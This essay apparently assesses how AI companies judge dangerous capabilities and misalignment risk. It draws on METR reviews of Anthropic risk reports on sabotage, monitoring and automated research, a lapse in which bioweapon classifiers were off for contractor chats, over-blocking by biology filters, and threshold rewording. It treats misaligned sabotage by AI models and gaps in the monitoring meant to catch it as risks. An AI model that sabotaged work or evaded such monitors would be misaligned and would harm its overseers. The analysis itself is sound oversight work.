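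METR's reviewers were less satisfied with the arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

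A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had likewise accepted that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low partly because their abilities were limited. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, a missed capability removes that reason, and the reviewers did not think the other protections were strong enough to replace it. The conclusion that risk is low will therefore need new support as models improve, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

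The November review, for which METR saw much more internal data, shows how much a default can matter. Anthropic treats its automated-research threshold as an early warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many past research problems a model can diagnose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a full substitute for its research staff.

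METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That possibility alone changes nothing under Anthropic's current policy, but it would have mattered under the 2025 policy, which required Anthropic to show that its models were far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could hardly have shown this when an informed reviewer thought the models might have crossed it.

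Anthropic plans to have protections in place by the time it reaches the threshold, including complete logs of its critical AI development and AI systems that search those logs for threats. thezvi describes Anthropic's progress on these protections as marginal, so if the models had already crossed the threshold, the protections were late.

Outsiders can't easily settle who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

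### What precaution has cost

The best figure for wrongly blocked requests comes from Fable 5's biology filter, which sends blocked questions to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, and in its tests the number of questions sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. If the new filter is as safe as the old one, roughly 85 of every 100 biology questions blocked at launch were harmless by Anthropic's later standard. The people who asked them still got an answer, but from the weaker model. Professional researchers lose more, because Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

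Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work unrelated to hacking. Axios reports that OpenAI warned they may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. When that happens, a ChatGPT user may have to review the flagged action, while a task run through OpenAI's API will stop.

Anthropic called the compute overhead of its Opus 4 classifiers "moderate" and gave no number, while OpenAI said its newer monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

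Restricting a hacking model also makes it harder for defenders to find flaws. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised in security, to a small group of approved customers and rated it Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's results. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. OpenAI limits access because the model is so capable of writing exploits, but withholding it from everyone would deprive defenders of its help in finding flaws like those in Firefox. Giving it to approved defenders preserves much of that benefit.

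The best evidence about exposure comes from an accident at Anthropic, whose biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught.

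Anthropic later had another model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made it seem more likely that there were other unknown gaps.

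This slightly favours the absence default. A great many people used unfiltered models that Anthropic could not show to be safe, and apparently nobody did anything terrible. But most of the conversations were short, and the search could find only what the checking model recognised. More importantly, the expected harm from a missed capability comes almost entirely from a very rare disaster, and one year without such a disaster is weak evidence about how rare it is.

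Estimates of that cost vary enormously. For novel biological weapons, thezvi reports estimates from one chance in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, and thinks even the top figure is too low. A 1% yearly risk of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so these estimates imply anything from about $100 million to tens of billions a year. Those figures cover the whole risk, and a filter can remove only the part that AI adds. Even an expensive filter is worth having at the top of the range if it removes a small share of the risk, but at the bottom, one that noticeably slows medical research could cost more than it saves.

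### Verdicts and precautions that changed later

In these decisions, no company later moved a released model from below a threshold to above it. This is only weak evidence that the original verdicts were right, because a company would usually have to retest an old model to discover a mistake, and it has little reason to do so once a newer model is out.

Changing a threshold's wording can also keep a model below it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, since Anthropic reportedly also says they may give relevant attackers significant uplift.

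One argument for the new wording is that a threshold every strong model crosses no longer helps anyone decide between them. thezvi expects companies to change a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous but technically below. He thinks the results have been sensible so far, but he wants companies to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because they can easily find reasons for an exception when a release is waiting.

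Companies have rarely withdrawn precautions. Anthropic never announced the finding that would have let it remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve them for known weapons. It narrowed the filter on Fable 5 but didn't remove it. This gives some support to the complaint that, in practice, tests can't overturn a default that assumes a capability is present. However, models kept improving, so by the time Anthropic could have cleared Opus 4, it had stronger models that needed the same protections.

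### Whether companies are cautious only when it is cheap

A sceptic could say that companies find they can't rule out danger from a model when they have safeguards ready that let them sell it anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below High and wrote that it was investing more in safeguards. Three months later, it rated a slightly better model High. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which it had prepared. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve in time without something like a pause.

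The timing has another explanation, though. Both companies began work on safeguards because they expected to soon be unable to rule the capability out. In that case, caution led the companies to prepare safeguards, rather than the safeguards leading them to be cautious. Some of the later precautions were also burdensome and had not been prepared in advance. Anthropic blocked nearly a whole science on its newest public model and kept Mythos 5 from general release, and OpenAI delayed Astra before it had finished assessing the model.

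On uncertain evidence, companies have accepted filters, restricted access and delays, but none of these decisions stopped the development of more capable models. This record supports only a narrower version of the sceptic's claim. Applying the cost rule would often lead to the same decisions, because a needless pause does more damage than a needless filter. The pattern therefore fits both a company that applies the rule honestly and one that avoids any precaution that would seriously hurt it. Outsiders could tell the two apart if companies said, before testing a model, how likely a dangerous capability would have to be for them to pause.
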